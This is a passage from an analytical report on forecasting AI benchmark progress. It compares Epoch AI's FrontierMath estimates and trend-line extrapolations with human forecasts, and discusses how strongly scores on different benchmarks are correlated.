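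ChatGPT Agent, the only model tested that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had. Epoch estimated that rerunning GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent indefinitely would raise the 57% to 64%. It guessed that the remaining models might add another six points, for an upper limit of 70%.

The best evidence for the method comes from Tier 4, where past success was a good guide to which problems the next model would solve. Before January 2026, AI models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once, although the best single score was 19%. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 11 of those 13 in one run, but only 4 of the other 35. On Tiers 1 to 3, the record also rose towards the 57%, reaching 40.7% in December and 50% by spring, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

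The solved share was less useful for predicting how high scores could go or when models would reach a given score. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4, above the 27% that all earlier models had solved between them. On SWE-bench Verified, the models Epoch tested had together solved 87% of the tasks, and a single model scored 93.9% a few months later. The solved share also doesn't show when a single model will reach it. A forecaster who had used the 57% solved share as the FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 would have been 16 points too high.

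Epoch also based its 70% limit on the assumption that about 10% of the problems were faulty. The later review found errors in 42%, so many problems that looked too hard were actually faulty. GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released ten days before Epoch published its estimate, apparently scores 56% on the corrected edition in a single run. With repeated runs, the models of that autumn could probably have solved well over 70% of a sound test. Epoch's estimate may have been right for the test as it stood, but it understated what the models could do.

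Epoch AI had separately projected from past scores that the record would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. That was too high for the old edition, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, and too low for the corrected edition, where Epoch put Claude Fable 5 at 87% in June.

### Did trend lines beat people?

The table compares trend lines with human forecasts in seven cases with enough earlier scores to draw a line. The OSWorld line repeats the gain in log odds from 2024, when the score rose from 12% to 24.5%. The Tier 4 line continues the rise from 5% in July 2025 to 31% in January 2026.

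| Forecast | Trend line | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 85% | 73% (Steinhardt) | 69.6% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 44% | 60% (AI Digest survey) | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, end of 2025 | 89% | 93% (Metaculus) | 93.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam without tools, end of 2025 | 36% to 43% | 51.9% (Metaculus) | 38.3% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, end of 2026 | 60% to 96% | about 80% (Cotra) | 94% by September |
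| FrontierMath Tier 4, end of 2026 | about 95% | about 64% (Manifold) | 97.6% by September |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 5.4 hours | 3.4 hours (expert panel) | 7 to 8 hours (estimate) |

Forecasters were closer than a trend line on MATH, OSWorld and GPQA, but the trend line was closer on Humanity's Last Exam, Tier 4 and the time horizon. On FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, which was closer depends on the starting score. The cases are too few, and too far from a random sample, to show that either method is better.

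Judgement seems to help in deciding whether the recent pace of progress will last, which a trend line cannot show. Steinhardt expected progress on MATH to slow to about 60% of its earlier pace, and it slowed even more. On OSWorld, respondents correctly expected progress to outrun a short, weak trend. But the expert panel expected growth in the time horizon to slow, and it sped up. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuing trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters, though many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

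A trend line is still a useful check on a forecast. A forecast of 64% for the Tier 4 record at the end of 2026 implied that progress would slow sharply, and drawing the line would have made this clear. Few Manifold traders seem to have had a specific reason to expect a slowdown, other than the possibility that some problems were faulty.

### Five tests, one advance

The AI Digest survey's results on five benchmarks are not five independent trials of people's judgement, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because newer models usually beat older ones on any test that covers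 many years of models. Some correlations were also based on as few as five models.

In a separate analysis for its post on "Claudiness", Epoch AI looked for the combinations of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The largest accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. The second largest separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at operating computers and software but weaker at mathematics and images.

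Epoch offered two explanations for the dominant factor. AI models may have a general ability that improves every skill at once, or companies may be paying to improve many separate skills at once. Forecasters would see similar scores in both cases until companies' priorities diverged. Some divergence is already visible. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index in September 2026 but scored 164 on the software index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These gaps are small compared with the 18 points the general record gained in 2026, so most tests still rise together.

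A standard formula shows how much evidence such correlations can remove. If *n* measurements have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For five measurements and a correlation of 0.73, that is about 1.3. For a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1.7. The correlation between forecast errors is probably lower than the correlation between scores, since the survey's median was too high on one test and too low on others. But the survey plainly supplied much less than five tests' worth of evidence about whether its respondents lean one way. Adding more respondents doesn't help either, because they all faced the same year of AI progress.

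The same problem affects comparisons across years. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, science and programming within a few months of each other, so anyone who failed to expect them was likely to be too low on all three. Forecasts that came due in 2022 were mostly too low, and so are most of those for 2026, while year-ahead forecasts for 2023 and 2025 missed in both directions. If forecasts that mostly missed in one direction in a given year were equally likely to be too low or too high, those for 2022 and 2026 would both be too low one time in four. Long-range forecasts that came due in 2024 and 2025 add little, since people made many of them in 2021 and 2022 and missed the same advance in language models that the 2022 forecasts had missed.
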